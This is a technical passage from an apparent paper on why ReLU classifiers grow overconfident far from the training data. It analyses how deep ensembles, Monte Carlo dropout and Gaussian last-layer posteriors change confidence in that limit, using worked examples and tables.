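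Weight decay removes another source of disagreement. A hidden unit that is off for every training input receives no gradient from the loss, so without weight decay it keeps its random initial weights. Far along a ray it may switch on and add a random amount to the slopes. Weight decay shrinks those weights. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, 100,000 steps of plain gradient descent multiply them by about 0.007. In a network with one hidden layer, the unit's contribution to a logit scales with the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, so it shrinks by a factor of about 20,000.

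If the members are linear classifiers trained with weight decay, they agree exactly, because the loss plus the penalty has a single minimum. They all converge to the same weights, whatever their initial weights and even if the data don't span every direction. Weight decay usually improves accuracy near the data, but here it also makes an ensemble less likely to be uncertain far away.

### Methods that force members apart

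Several training methods are designed to keep members different. An anchored ensemble replaces ordinary weight decay with a penalty on the distance between a member's weights and its own fixed random vector, the anchor. Weight components that the data don't affect therefore settle at the anchor's values instead of at zero. The table below compares the methods on the two-point example. The penalty coefficient is 0.01, and each anchor has a first component of 0 and a second component drawn from a standard normal distribution.

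| Training | w₁ | Standard deviation of w₂ | Share on the ray through (1, 1) | Share on the ray through (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, t = 76 | 5 | 1 | above 0.9999 | 0.69 |
| No penalty, t = 11,000 | 10 | 1 | above 0.9999 | 0.84 |
| No penalty, t without limit | grows forever | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight decay, fully trained | 3.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anchored, fully trained | 3.9 | 1 | above 0.9999 | 0.65 |

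Anchoring preserves disagreement no matter how long training lasts, but only in directions where the anchors outweigh the data. On the ray through (1, 1) the anchored ensemble is almost as certain as the others. Anchoring also doesn't guarantee that any particular ensemble of five will disagree, since the anchors are random and may all favour one class.

Randomised priors add a fixed random function to each member, and training adjusts the rest of the member so that the sum fits the data. Far along the ray, the member's slopes are those of the trained part plus those of the random function. If the random function is a ReLU network, its slopes change the member's vote wherever they are large enough to outweigh the trained ones. If the random function is bounded, for example because its last hidden layer uses tanh, its slopes far along the ray are zero. It can still raise uncertainty near the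 data, but it doesn't change any votes in the limit unless the trained slopes are tied.

He and colleagues add a random function to each member of an ensemble of wide networks, designed so that each trained member is an exact sample from a Bayesian posterior. Members of ordinary ensembles trained on the squared loss are not exact posterior samples, even at infinite width. Without biases, the added function grows in proportion to α along a ray. He and colleagues proved that the modified ensemble has the same mean as an ordinary one and at least as much variance everywhere, so the vote share either moves towards 0.5 or stays the same. In the two-point example, it falls from 0.962 to 0.848 at 30° and from 0.853 to 0.744 at 45°, but remains 1 on the ray through a training point.

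Their experiments gave mixed results. They trained ensembles of small ReLU networks on MNIST and tested them on a mixture of digits and letters, counting every prediction on a letter as wrong. Among predictions with confidence above 0.6, the modified ensembles had an error more than 15% lower than the alternatives, but their error on digits rose by about 0.2%. The ensembles showed no clear difference on CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers. They note that their analysis assumes networks stay close to their initial weights, which real networks may not do.

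Repulsive ensembles add a term to the training objective that pushes members apart, and its effect far along a ray depends on where the repulsion acts. Pushing weights apart does not guarantee that members disagree, because reordering a network's hidden units can move its weights a long way without changing any output. Pushing apart predictions on the training inputs does not constrain the slopes in the outer region. To affect the limit directly, the repulsion would have to act on inputs already in the outer regions, and it would then cover only the rays those inputs represent.

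### Whether disagreement explains the benefits of ensembles

The usual explanation for the success of deep ensembles is that their members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* by decomposing the ensemble's uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, so it is 0 when one class has all the probability. When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its uncertainty is exactly the variance between members plus the members' mean uncertainty.

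One study evaluated ten ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar test images included new photographs of the same classes and artificially corrupted images. The variance between members was higher on unfamiliar images. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, the variance was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. The differences were a few percentage points at most, or not statistically significant. Members disagreed more on unfamiliar images because each member was less certain there.

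Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network, a WideResNet-18-4, that matched its overall performance. Both improved on a single ResNet-18, largely on the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.76 on a newly collected version of it. In a separate test with 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, an ensemble's accuracy on familiar images predicted its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, just as for single networks. This also held for ensembles that mixed architectures and ensembles from Monte Carlo dropout. They still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve performance, but found no reason beyond practical convenience to prefer it to a suitable larger network.

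This equivalence cannot hold along every ray, because a larger ReLU network still becomes certain on almost every ray where an ensemble's members vote for different classes. If the members split three to two, the ensemble's uncertainty on this scale approaches 0.48, all of it variance between members, while the larger network's approaches 0.

The results of Abe and colleagues give some reason to expect members to agree far from the data. On familiar images, members that are all nearly certain usually agree, because confident predictions there are mostly correct. Every member becomes certain far along a ray, so members would nearly always agree there if the relation that Abe and colleagues found between variance and individual certainty still held. But this extrapolates well beyond their test images, which were photographs of recognisable objects and included no scaled inputs.

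Later work has not settled the question. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, proved that a deep ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging under a prior determined by the data. That prior puts all its mass on the trained members, and the posterior is identical to it. The theorem gives the ensemble a Bayesian justification but adds no disagreement, and it applies whether or not the members agree. It also assumes that some setting of the weights attains the maximum likelihood, which is false for separable data with the logistic loss unless something bounds the weights. The 2026 comparison by Hofman and colleagues used a ResNet-50, so it does not show whether a larger single network would have matched the ensemble.

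### Measuring the votes directly

Counting votes along rays would take little compute, since one extra forward pass per member and input, with all biases set to zero, gives the slopes. After training, batch normalisation, which many image networks use to rescale the values in each layer, multiplies by one constant and adds another. The added constant counts as a bias, so it is also set to zero. The slope gap is worth recording along with the vote, since it determines how far along the ray the vote takes effect.

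The number of members would matter more than the number of rays. If nine in ten training runs favour one class on a ray, the standard error of that estimated share is 0.13 with five members and 0.03 with a hundred. The choice of rays also matters, because results could differ greatly between rays through test images, random noise and single features. Training the same architecture with and without weight decay, and with and without anchors, would then show how much each changes the vote.

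The experiments of Grefsrud and colleagues and of Ulmer and Cinà offer only indirect evidence, from synthetic two-dimensional data. They do not show how often the members of an image classifier with ten or a thousand classes would agree.

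## Dropout masks as ReLU subnetworks

The members of a Monte Carlo dropout ensemble all come from one trained network and differ only in which units the mask removes. The limit for deep ensembles still applies, with masks in place of training runs. The new question is how often two masks of the same network favour different classes far along a ray.

### A fixed mask leaves a ReLU network

In what follows, p is the dropout rate, the probability of removing a unit. Current software usually multiplies each remaining unit by 1/(1 − p) to keep the expected output the same. For one mask, collect these factors in a diagonal matrix M for each hidden layer, with 0 for every removed unit. The three-layer network becomes

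f(x) = W₃M₂D₂(W₂M₁D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

The matrices D₁ and D₂ depend on x, but M₁ and M₂ do not. Multiplying a unit's output by a constant is equivalent to multiplying its outgoing weights by that constant, so the subnetwork is an ordinary ReLU network with some weights set to zero. It has its own linear regions, as Ulmer and Cinà note for resampled masks, and its own outer region along each ray. If one class has the largest slope there, the subnetwork's probability for that class tends to 1. Some engineers also drop input features, which replaces x with a masked copy whose scaled versions still form a ray.

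With H droppable units there are at most 2ᴴ masks, and a mask that removes r of them has probability pʳ(1 − p)ᴴ⁻ʳ. The exact dropout average weights each subnetwork's softmax output by the probability of its mask. Far along the ray, each class's probability tends to its mask mass, the total probability of the masks that vote for it, by the same argument as for vote shares in a deep ensemble.

Suppose dropout at rate 0.5 acts on the three hidden units of the small network from the earlier examples, just before the last layer. On the ray through (1, 2), the third unit is already off, so only the first two matter. Their outputs are 3α − 1 and α, and dropout doubles the output of each unit it keeps.

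| Units kept | Probability | Slopes | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 6, 2, 0 | Class 1 |
| First only | 0.25 | 6, 0, 0 | Class 1 |
| Second only | 0.25 | 0, 2, 0 | Class 2 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0, 0, 0 | None |

When dropout removes both units, the logits are all zero and each class has probability 1/3. The averaged probabilities therefore tend to 0.583, 0.333 and 0.083 as α grows. At α = 1 they are 0.568, 0.314 and 0.118, so the confidence hardly changes along the ray. Without dropout, the confidence rises from 0.665 toward 1.

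In practice, nobody enumerates the masks of a large network. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes the usual alternative for a two-class task, averaging the outputs of the sigmoid (the two-class version of the softmax) over a sample of masks. Because this averages probabilities, the mask-mass limit applies.

With S sampled passes, the share of votes for a class estimates its mask mass v, with a standard error of √(v(1 − v)/S). Grefsrud and colleagues used 200 passes, which gives a standard error of at most 0.035, and found that using 50 or 500 did not significantly change their results. More passes reduce this error but don't change v. Their near-zero spread at radii of up to 1,000 therefore implies that almost all the mask mass was on one class. A class with 1% of the mass could still have gone undetected,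 since all 200 passes would miss it with probability 0.13.

### Fixed and resampled masks along the ray

The limit of a sampled average depends on how the masks are drawn. If the same S masks are used for every α, each forward pass is a fixed continuous function of α, and so is the average. As α grows, the average probability of each class approaches the fraction of the S masks whose subnetworks predict that class.

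If each α gets new masks, the curve does not converge as α grows. Suppose masks that vote for class 1 have a total probability of 0.7 and each point uses 20 passes. Even at very large α, the estimated probability of class 1 varies between points with a standard deviation of about 0.10, because each point is a new sample of 20 votes. An engineer can easily cause this by accident when evaluating many values of α in one batch, because Gal and Ghahramani's method samples a new mask for every input point.

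Resampling the masks at each α doesn't change the expected class probabilities, because the distribution of masks doesn't depend on α. At every α, the expected probability of each class is the exact dropout average, which tends to that class's mask mass as α grows. As with vote shares, the largest sampled probability is on average slightly above the largest mass, and this bias is the same for fixed and resampled masks.

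### Masks that leave the output constant

In the small network, the mask that removes both active units never produces a confident output. If dropout is applied before the last layer and n units there have outputs that grow along the ray, a mask removes all n with probability pⁿ. The logits are then constant in the outer region, with values that depend on the last-layer biases, so the sample gives the same probabilities at every distance there.

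For n = 3 and p = 0.5, a dropout pass drops all three units with probability 0.125, which makes its output constant along the ray. The probability that at least one of 20 passes is constant is 0.93. If all three units favour class 1 in a two-class problem without biases, the masks that keep at least one unit have a total probability of 0.875, and their confidence in class 1 tends to 1 far along the ray. The constant masks give class 1 a probability of 0.5, so the limiting confidence of the average is 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.9375. A bias difference of 2 in favour of class 1 would raise it to 0.985.

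Such a mask makes every entry of V zero, which violates the assumption in Ulmer and Cinà's theorem on uncertainty scores. The conclusion still holds because a constant output has already converged.

The probability pⁿ falls quickly as the number of active units rises. It is about 0.001 for ten units at a dropout rate of 0.5, or for three units at a rate of 0.1. With dropout in several layers, dropping every growing unit in any one layer is enough to make the output constant. A network with two hidden layers of ten units has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) masks. At least 2,047 of them give a constant output because they empty one or both layers, and more do if some units are off on the ray.

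In a residual network (ResNet), skip connections add each block's input to its output. If a mask removes all the units in a block, the block's input passes through unchanged and still grows with α. The network's output then becomes constant only if dropout also acts on the features after the last block and removes all those that grow.

### The winning mask mass with dropout before the last layer

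When dropout acts only before the last layer, the features are identical in every pass, and the mask mass for two classes has a simple approximation. Let rᵢ be the rate at which hidden unit i grows with α. Multiply it by the unit's weight for class 1 minus its weight for class 2. The result, aᵢ, is the unit's contribution to the slope difference between the classes. A mask keeps unit i if mᵢ = 1 and removes it if mᵢ = 0, so the slope difference in that subnetwork is

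D = Σ mᵢaᵢ

The factor 1/(1 − p) does not appear because it cannot change the sign of D. The mean of D is (1 − p)Σaᵢ. The mᵢ are independent and each has variance p(1 − p), so the variance of D is p(1 − p)Σaᵢ². Baldi and Sadowski (2014), in *The dropout learning algorithm*, point out that a masked sum like this is approximately normal under reasonable assumptions. (They write p for the probability of keeping a unit.) Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the approximate mask mass of the winning class:

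Φ(√((1 − p)/p) · |Σaᵢ| / √(Σaᵢ²))

As before, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

For 100 units with equal contributions and p = 0.1, the square root is 3 and the ratio is 100/10, so the argument is 30. The normal approximation then gives a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹⁷ that a mask predicts the other class. The approximation is inaccurate this far into the tail, and the true probability is zero because every unit contributes towards the same class. The only mask that does not predict that class is the one that removes all 100 units, which has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

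If 60 units contribute +1 each and 40 contribute −1, with p = 0.5, the argument is 20/10 = 2, which gives a mass of 0.977. In an exact calculation, class 1 wins in 97.2% of masks, class 2 wins in 1.8%, and the contributions cancel in the remaining 1.1%. A tied mask leaves a constant logit difference, so it behaves like a mask that removes every unit. Without biases, it gives each class 0.5, and the limiting confidence is 0.977, which matches the formula. Twenty passes would all vote for class 1 with probability 0.56.

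Exact ties occur here because the contributions have equal sizes. With unequal real-valued contributions, ties almost surely disappear, except under the mask that removes every contribution. Some masks still leave a slope difference close to zero, and their outputs become certain only very far along the ray.

The approximation needs many contributions of similar size. Suppose 100 units contribute +1 each and one contributes −50. At p = 0.5 the formula gives 0.84, but the limiting confidence without biases is 0.75. Dropout removes the large unit half the time, and class 1 then wins. The rest of the time, the other units are as likely to fall short of 50 as to exceed it.

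With more than two classes, the formula applies to the leading class against each rival. The probability that at least one rival wins is at most the sum of the probabilities that each one does. With ten classes and an argument of 4 for each of the nine rivals, the leading class wins with probability at least 0.9997 over the dropout masks, within the accuracy of the approximation.

### Width and cancellation

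If the contributions are equal in size and a fixed share favours each class, the ratio |Σaᵢ| / √(Σaᵢ²) grows with the square root of the number of units. The table shows the approximate winning mass.

| Units for and against the winner | Dropout rate | 100 units | 400 units | 1,600 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.99997 | above 0.99999 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.99997 |
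| 52% and 48% | 0.5 | 0.655 | 0.788 | 0.945 |
| 52% and 48% | 0.1 | 0.885 | 0.992 | above 0.99999 |

So in a wide layer, nearly all masks agree even when the units are almost evenly divided. A low dropout rate has a similar effect. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 triples the argument, as would using nine times as many units.

Width has no such effect if the contributions aᵢ are independent draws from a distribution centred on zero. They then cancel enough that their sum grows only like √n, as does √(Σaᵢ²), so the ratio stays around 1 at any width. Averaged over such draws, the winning mass is about 0.75 at p = 0.5 and 0.90 at p = 0.1. A ray in a direction that training never constrained could come close to this case.

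Gal and Ghahramani trained ReLU networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer on past atmospheric CO₂ concentrations and extrapolated to later dates. The standard deviation across dropout passes kept increasing with distance from the data, whereas in a network with tanh units it stayed bounded. In a regression, this spread shows the uncertainty directly because the output is the prediction. In a classifier, the mean and standard deviation of the logit difference are both proportional to α far from the data. Their ratio is constant, so the mask mass stays the same as the spread grows.

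### Why trained masks tend to agree

Dropout training itself reduces disagreement between masks. In *Understanding Dropout*, Baldi and Sadowski work this out for a single linear unit with inputs Iᵢ and weights wᵢ, trained on the squared error. The expected gradient under dropout is the gradient of

(error of the averaged network) + ½ Σ wᵢ²Iᵢ² p(1 − p)

The second term is half the variance of the output across masks, so training lowers both the average error and the disagreement between masks. The penalty favours spreading a prediction over many units. One unit contributing 2 gives a sum of squares of 4, whereas two units contributing 1 each give 2. For a sigmoid output, Baldi and Sadowski find approximately the same penalty multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, which shrinks as the network becomes more certain.

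The penalty acts only at training inputs. If biases matter little, the contributions aᵢ on a ray through a training point are roughly proportional to those at the point, so the agreement extends outwards. The penalty does not discourage cancellation on rays far from every training point.

Subnetworks also agree because they share weights. In *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) note that dropout never trains the vast majority of subnetworks for even one step. These subnetworks work because each update also changes every other subnetwork that uses the same weights. To test the effect of this sharing, they trained 360 separate networks on MNIST, each with one mask fixed throughout training and its own resample of the data. The combined error of all 360 was 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for one network trained with ordinary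 dropout. The comparison was not entirely fair, since they had chosen the training settings for dropout, but it suggests that weight sharing does more than reduce the computation a large ensemble needs. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly do not count dropout, whether in all layers or only the last, among the methods whose members explore several distinct solutions.

Recent theory also implies that masks matter less in large networks. In *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets*, Maass and Chizat (2026) compare dropout with a method that masks only the gradients, not the forward pass. They prove that, at a fixed dropout rate, the training dynamics of the two methods converge as a ResNet becomes deeper and wider, so the random variation that masks add to the forward pass vanishes. They cite a 2025 analysis that reached the same conclusion for wide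 two-layer networks.

The theorem shows that for a network with L blocks of M units and an independent mask for each unit, the difference between the two methods shrinks like 1/L + 1/√(LM), apart from a logarithmic factor. Stochastic depth, which drops whole blocks, gives roughly 1/√L instead. Widening the blocks does not reduce that bound, so a network with stochastic depth must be deep before its masks nearly agree.

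These results hold for a finite training set of bounded inputs, and the constants depend on the bound. The theorem also assumes smooth blocks, which excludes ReLUs. It therefore doesn't establish that masks agree far along a ray. The last-layer formula also suggests that masks agree for a layer without full cancellation, since the standard deviation of D relative to its mean shrinks like 1/√n.

Maass and Chizat expect other effects if the dropout rate changes with network size so that only a few units survive. In one possible case, n last-layer units contribute equally and dropout keeps each with probability c/n, so about c remain at any width. The argument of Φ in the last-layer formula then stays near √c, and the probability of losing every unit tends to e⁻ᶜ. For c = 4, about 1.8% of masks give a constant output even in an infinitely wide layer.

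### Weight scaling and the geometric mean over masks

Most engineers who train with dropout don't sample masks after training. They run the whole network once, which Gal and Ghahramani call standard dropout. They multiply the outgoing weights of each droppable unit by 1 − p, unless the software already scaled up the remaining units during training. Either way, the result is a single ReLU network, and its confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray.

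When dropout acts only before the last layer, a single pass with scaled weights gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of the predictions over all masks, as Baldi and Sadowski prove. As in an ensemble, taking this mean is the same as averaging the logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of the masked hidden values plus a bias, so averaging over masks replaces each mask entry mᵢ by its mean, 1 − p, as weight scaling does. *Maxout Networks* (2013) states the result for p = 0.5, where the weights are halved, and notes that it is only approximate in deeper networks.

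Weight scaling therefore averages the logits over the masks, while Monte Carlo dropout averages the probabilities over the same masks. In the small network at α = 1, the four masks give logits of (4, 2, 0), (4, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Their mean is (2, 1, 0), the logits of the full network, and the confidence is 0.665. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.568. Far along the ray, the confidence approaches 1 with weight scaling and 0.583 with Monte Carlo dropout.

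Near the data, weight scaling and averaging over dropout masks usually give similar error rates. Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 50 networks, each with two hidden layers of ten ReLUs, on each of seven two-class tasks and ran all 2²⁰ masks on every test point. The error rates of weight scaling and the exact geometric mean did not differ significantly on any task. The geometric and arithmetic means gave error rates within 0.75 percentage points of each other. These comparisons measure only error rates on ordinary test inputs, not how much the confidences differ.

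For one sigmoid output with arithmetic mean E over the masks, Baldi and Sadowski estimate that the normalised geometric mean differs from E by at most about 2E(1 − E)|1 − 2E|, which never exceeds 0.193. Simulations on an MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 1,200 units agreed with the estimate for a typical input. But the derivation expands the outputs around 0.5 and discards the higher-order terms, which matter most when the outputs are close to 0 or 1. If the small network has only classes 1 and 2, then far along the ray through (1, 2) the arithmetic mean for class 1 tends to 0.625 and the geometric mean to 1. Their difference tends to 0.375, but the estimated maximum is 0.117.

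With dropout in earlier layers, weight scaling can even give a different class from the geometric mean it approximates, because a ReLU's average output over masks is not the ReLU of its average input. Baldi and Sadowski show that if the input is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the two differ by about 0.4σ. Along a ray, σ grows in proportion to α, so this error grows as fast as the logits.

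For example, consider two units that both output α, with dropout at rate 0.5 doubling each output it keeps. A unit in the next layer computes the logit of class 1 as ReLU(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the two outputs after dropout. The logit of class 2 is 0.25α and comes from a unit that dropout never removes. The slope of class 1 is 2 when only the first unit remains and 0 for the other three masks. Its mean is 0.5, so the exact geometric mean over masks becomes certain of class 1 as α grows. With weight scaling, the two inputs cancel, so the slope of class 1 is 0 and the network becomes certain of class 2. Monte Carlo dropout also predicts class 2, but its confidence tends to 0.75.

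## Gaussian posteriors over the last layer

A Gaussian last-layer posterior adds normally distributed noise to a network's final weights and keeps every earlier layer fixed, whereas dropout before the last layer randomizes the final weights by switching units off. Far along an input ray, confidence under the Gaussian posterior approaches a limit strictly below 1, provided the noise can move the weights in every direction. That limit may be far below 1 or only negligibly below it, depending on how large the noise is relative to the trained weights.

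### Fitting a Gaussian to a trained network

With two classes, the predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Let the features h(x) be the outputs of the last hidden layer, and let w hold each unit's weight for class 1 minus its weight for class 2. If the last layer has no bias, the logit difference is w · h(x), and its sigmoid is the probability of class 1.

Ordinary training produces a single vector μ for w. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* uses the Laplace approximation to get a distribution around it. Weight decay is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and some variance σ₀², the prior variance. The trained weights are then a peak of the probability distribution over weights given the data. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian at this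 peak and matches its curvature there, which gives the covariance

Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and H is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)hᵢhᵢᵀ over the training examples, where hᵢ is the feature vector of example i and pᵢ its predicted probability of class 1. Each example therefore reduces the uncertainty along its own feature vector, most strongly when pᵢ is close to 1/2. In a direction orthogonal to every example's feature vector, the variance stays at σ₀².

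The method needs no retraining. A ResNet-152 has 2,048 features, so with two classes the method requires inverting one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. With K classes the matrix has 2,048K rows, which is about two million for ImageNet, so larger problems need a further approximation to H. On CIFAR-10, fitting the last-layer Gaussian took 23 seconds, and using it raised the time to classify the test set from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds. Two methods that put a Gaussian on all layers took 100 and 151 seconds to classify the same test set.

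### The probit approximation and Theorem 2.4

If w is normal, so is the logit difference, with mean m = μ · h and variance v = hᵀΣh. The prediction is the average of the sigmoid over this distribution, which has no closed form. The probit approximation replaces the sigmoid with the normal distribution function Φ, after rescaling its input so that the two curves nearly coincide. The average of Φ over a normal distribution is known exactly and equals Φ(m/√(8/π + v)). Swapping Φ back for a sigmoid gives

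p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

In the outer region the features are αu + c, where u is the feature vector of the same network at x with all biases set to zero. As α grows, m and √v both grow in proportion to it, so α cancels and the confidence tends to

sigmoid(|μ · u| / √((π/8) uᵀΣu))

Theorem 2.4 bounds this limit for every x at once:

sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min(Σ)))

λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the smallest variance that the noise has in any direction. The proof uses two inequalities. |μ · u| is at most ‖μ‖‖u‖, and uᵀΣu is at least λ_min(Σ)‖u‖², so the length of u cancels as well. Theorem 2.3 gives a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the weights, after replacing the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. But the last layer alone is enough.

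For classes 1 and 2 of the small network, μ = (1, −1, 0). On the ray through (1, 2), u = (3, 1, 0), so μ · u = 2. If the weights are independent, each with variance 0.1, the standard deviation of w · u is √(0.1 × 10) = 1. The probit limit is then 0.961, while the theorem's bound is 0.9992. The bound is loose because it covers the case where u points in the same direction as μ, which is impossible here because μ has a negative entry and features are never negative.

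### The exact limit

Theorem 2.4 is a statement about the approximation. The exact average also has a simple limit, which follows from the argument for vote shares. For any sampled w, the logit difference in the outer region is αw · u + w · c. If w · u is positive, the sampled network's probability for class 1 tends to 1, and if it is negative, to 0. A tie has probability zero whenever uᵀΣu is positive. The sigmoid never leaves the interval from 0 to 1, so the limit of the average is the average of the limits, and the probability of class 1 tends to the share of weight samples with w · u > 0. The limiting confidence is therefore

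Φ(|μ · u| / √(uᵀΣu))

This has the same form as the vote share in an ensemble of very wide networks. For a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, it is Φ(2), or 0.977. The small network approaches it as follows.

| α | Trained weights only | Gaussian, exact average | Gaussian, probit approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.712 | 0.714 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.963 | 0.947 |
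| 10 | above 0.99999 | 0.973 | 0.956 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.977 | 0.961 |

The gap between 0.977 and 0.961 comes from the last step of the approximation, which replaces Φ with a sigmoid. The expression before that step, Φ(m/√(8/π + v)), has the exact limit, 0.977.

The gap also means that the exact average can exceed the theorem's bound. For a network with one hidden unit, μ = 2 and variance 1, the bound is 0.961, but the exact confidence tends to 0.977 along any ray where the unit grows. The exact average is at most Φ(√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

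Each sampled network's confidence still approaches 1, as it does for each member of an ensemble. The limit of the averaged confidence is below 1 because a normal variable with positive variance takes both signs, so some share of the weight samples always predicts the other class. This isn't guaranteed with five trained networks, which may all predict the same class. But if the mean of w · u is five times its standard deviation, only about three samples in ten million predict the other class, and no user could distinguish the limit from 1.

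If no feature grows along the ray, u is zero and the output is constant in the outer region, so the formula doesn't apply. A random bias in the last layer doesn't change the limit, because its variance doesn't grow with α.

### More than two classes

*Being Bayesian* proves its theorems only for two classes and describes extending them as not straightforward. But the exact argument extends easily. With K classes, the slopes along the ray are jointly normal, and the probability of each class tends to the share of weight samples in which that class has the largest slope. If Σ has full rank and u is not zero, every ordering of the slopes has positive probability, so each class's limiting probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

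In the small network with all three classes and an independent variance of 0.1 on each last-layer weight, the slopes on the ray through (1, 2) have means 3, 1 and 0, and each has standard deviation 1. The limiting class probabilities are 0.912, 0.076 and 0.012.

The usual closed-form approximation for K classes divides each mean logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is that logit's variance, and applies the softmax. Here it gives limits of 0.953, 0.039 and 0.008. It overstates the confidence because it uses the variance of each logit separately, whereas the split of probability between two classes depends on the variance of the difference between their logits. For independent logits with equal variance, that is twice the variance of one logit.

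With more than two classes, averaging over a Gaussian can also change the predicted class. This cannot happen with two, because the class with the larger mean slope has the larger slope in more than half of the samples. Suppose three classes have slopes with means 1, 0 and 0, and the first slope is almost fixed while the other two have very large standard deviations. The first slope is the largest in only about a quarter of samples, so the first class gets a probability of about 0.25 and the others about 0.375 each, although the trained network predicts the first.

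### A few samples can still be unanimous

The formulas above describe the full Gaussian average. In practice, engineers often average the softmax outputs of a fixed number of weight samples, which is again a finite ensemble. If 97.7% of the weight samples predict class 1, ten samples all do so with probability 0.79, and the sampled confidence then tends to 1. The probability that all samples predict class 1 falls to 0.63 for twenty samples and 0.10 for a hundred. If the mean is three standard deviations from zero, a hundred samples all predict the same class with probability 0.87.

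Drawing more samples takes little extra compute, because the features are computed only once and each sample adds one matrix multiplication. With two classes, no sampling is necessary. One forward pass without biases gives u, and two products then give μ · u and uᵀΣu.

As in any finite ensemble, the largest vote share also tends to exceed 1/K when the true limit is close to 1/K. If each of 100 samples puts all its probability on one of ten classes chosen at random, the most common class still gets about 15 samples on average.

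### The same calculation for dropout

Dropout before the last layer gives w a covariance too. At dropout rate p, the weight of unit i is μᵢ/(1 − p) or zero, and its variance is μᵢ²p/(1 − p). The covariance is diagonal and has a zero eigenvalue whenever some unit has the same weight for both classes. The bound in Theorem 2.4 is then 1, which any confidence satisfies.

That does not make dropout itself overconfident. A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as dropout would have the limit given earlier for dropout before the last layer, and the ratio inside Φ is at most √(n(1 − p)/p), where n is the number of growing units that favour one class or the other. A unit with equal weights for both classes adds nothing to the variance or the mean.

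The more important difference is that Gaussian noise can reverse the sign of a unit's contribution, whereas a mask can only remove it. Take four units that contribute equally towards class 1, with p = 0.5. The matching Gaussian has a mean two standard deviations above zero, so 2.3% of its samples favour class 2 and its limit is 0.977. Of the 16 dropout masks, 15 favour class 1 and the other removes every unit, which without biases gives a confidence of 0.5, so the dropout limit is 0.969. At p = 0.1, the empty mask has a probability of 0.0001, and about one in a billion Gaussian samples favours class 2.

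### The prior variance and its cost near the data

The prior variance σ₀² comes from weight decay, but many engineers tune it separately after training. Increasing it never reduces any eigenvalue of Σ, so the confidence at every input falls or stays the same. Proposition 2.5 covers the Gaussian over all layers, and Proposition A.4 covers the last layer alone. The confidence returns to that of the trained network as σ₀² goes to zero, and falls to a level that depends on H as σ₀² goes to infinity.

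The bound on that level in Proposition A.4 appears to contain a misprint. It multiplies by the largest eigenvalue of H where the proof implies division, so more training data would make the model less certain. With division, the proposition bounds the confidence by sigmoid(|μ · h| / √(1 + π‖h‖²/(8λ_max(H)))).

The linear classifier trained on the two points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) illustrates the effect of tuning. Its features are the inputs. The earlier weight decay coefficient of 0.01 gives μ = (3.914, 0) and corresponds to a prior variance of σ₀² = 100. In the table, μ stays fixed at this value and only the prior variance used for Σ changes. All values are exact averages.

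| Prior variance | Confidence at the training points | Limit on the ray through (1, 0) | Limit through (1, 1) | Limit through (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 0.980 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.99997 | 0.997 | 0.652 |
| 10 | 0.888 | 0.927 | 0.827 | 0.549 |
| 100 | 0.788 | 0.805 | 0.639 | 0.516 |

The members of an ensemble trained with the same weight decay agree on all three rays. The Gaussian posterior makes the predictions disagree again, most of all in the direction the data never covered. But the setting that lowers confidence well below 1 far along all the rays also lowers it at the training points, from 0.980 to 0.788. On the ray through (1, 0), the limiting confidence is 0.778 even with infinite prior variance, because the two training points partly determine that weight.

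*Being Bayesian* therefore rejects both simple ways of choosing σ₀². Making it as large as possible gives underconfident predictions on ordinary inputs, and maximising the likelihood of held-out data uses only points close to the training set. The paper instead uses a method that rewards high confidence on held-out examples and low confidence on images of uniform noise.

The two-class experiments used the two classes in each dataset that were hardest for a network to distinguish. Kristiadi and his co-authors made the far inputs by multiplying uniform noise images by 100. The table gives mean confidence in percent, where 50 is the lowest possible value.

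| Task | Test images, one network | Test images, last-layer Laplace | Scaled noise, one network | Scaled noise, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 76.4 | 98.9 | 50.6 |
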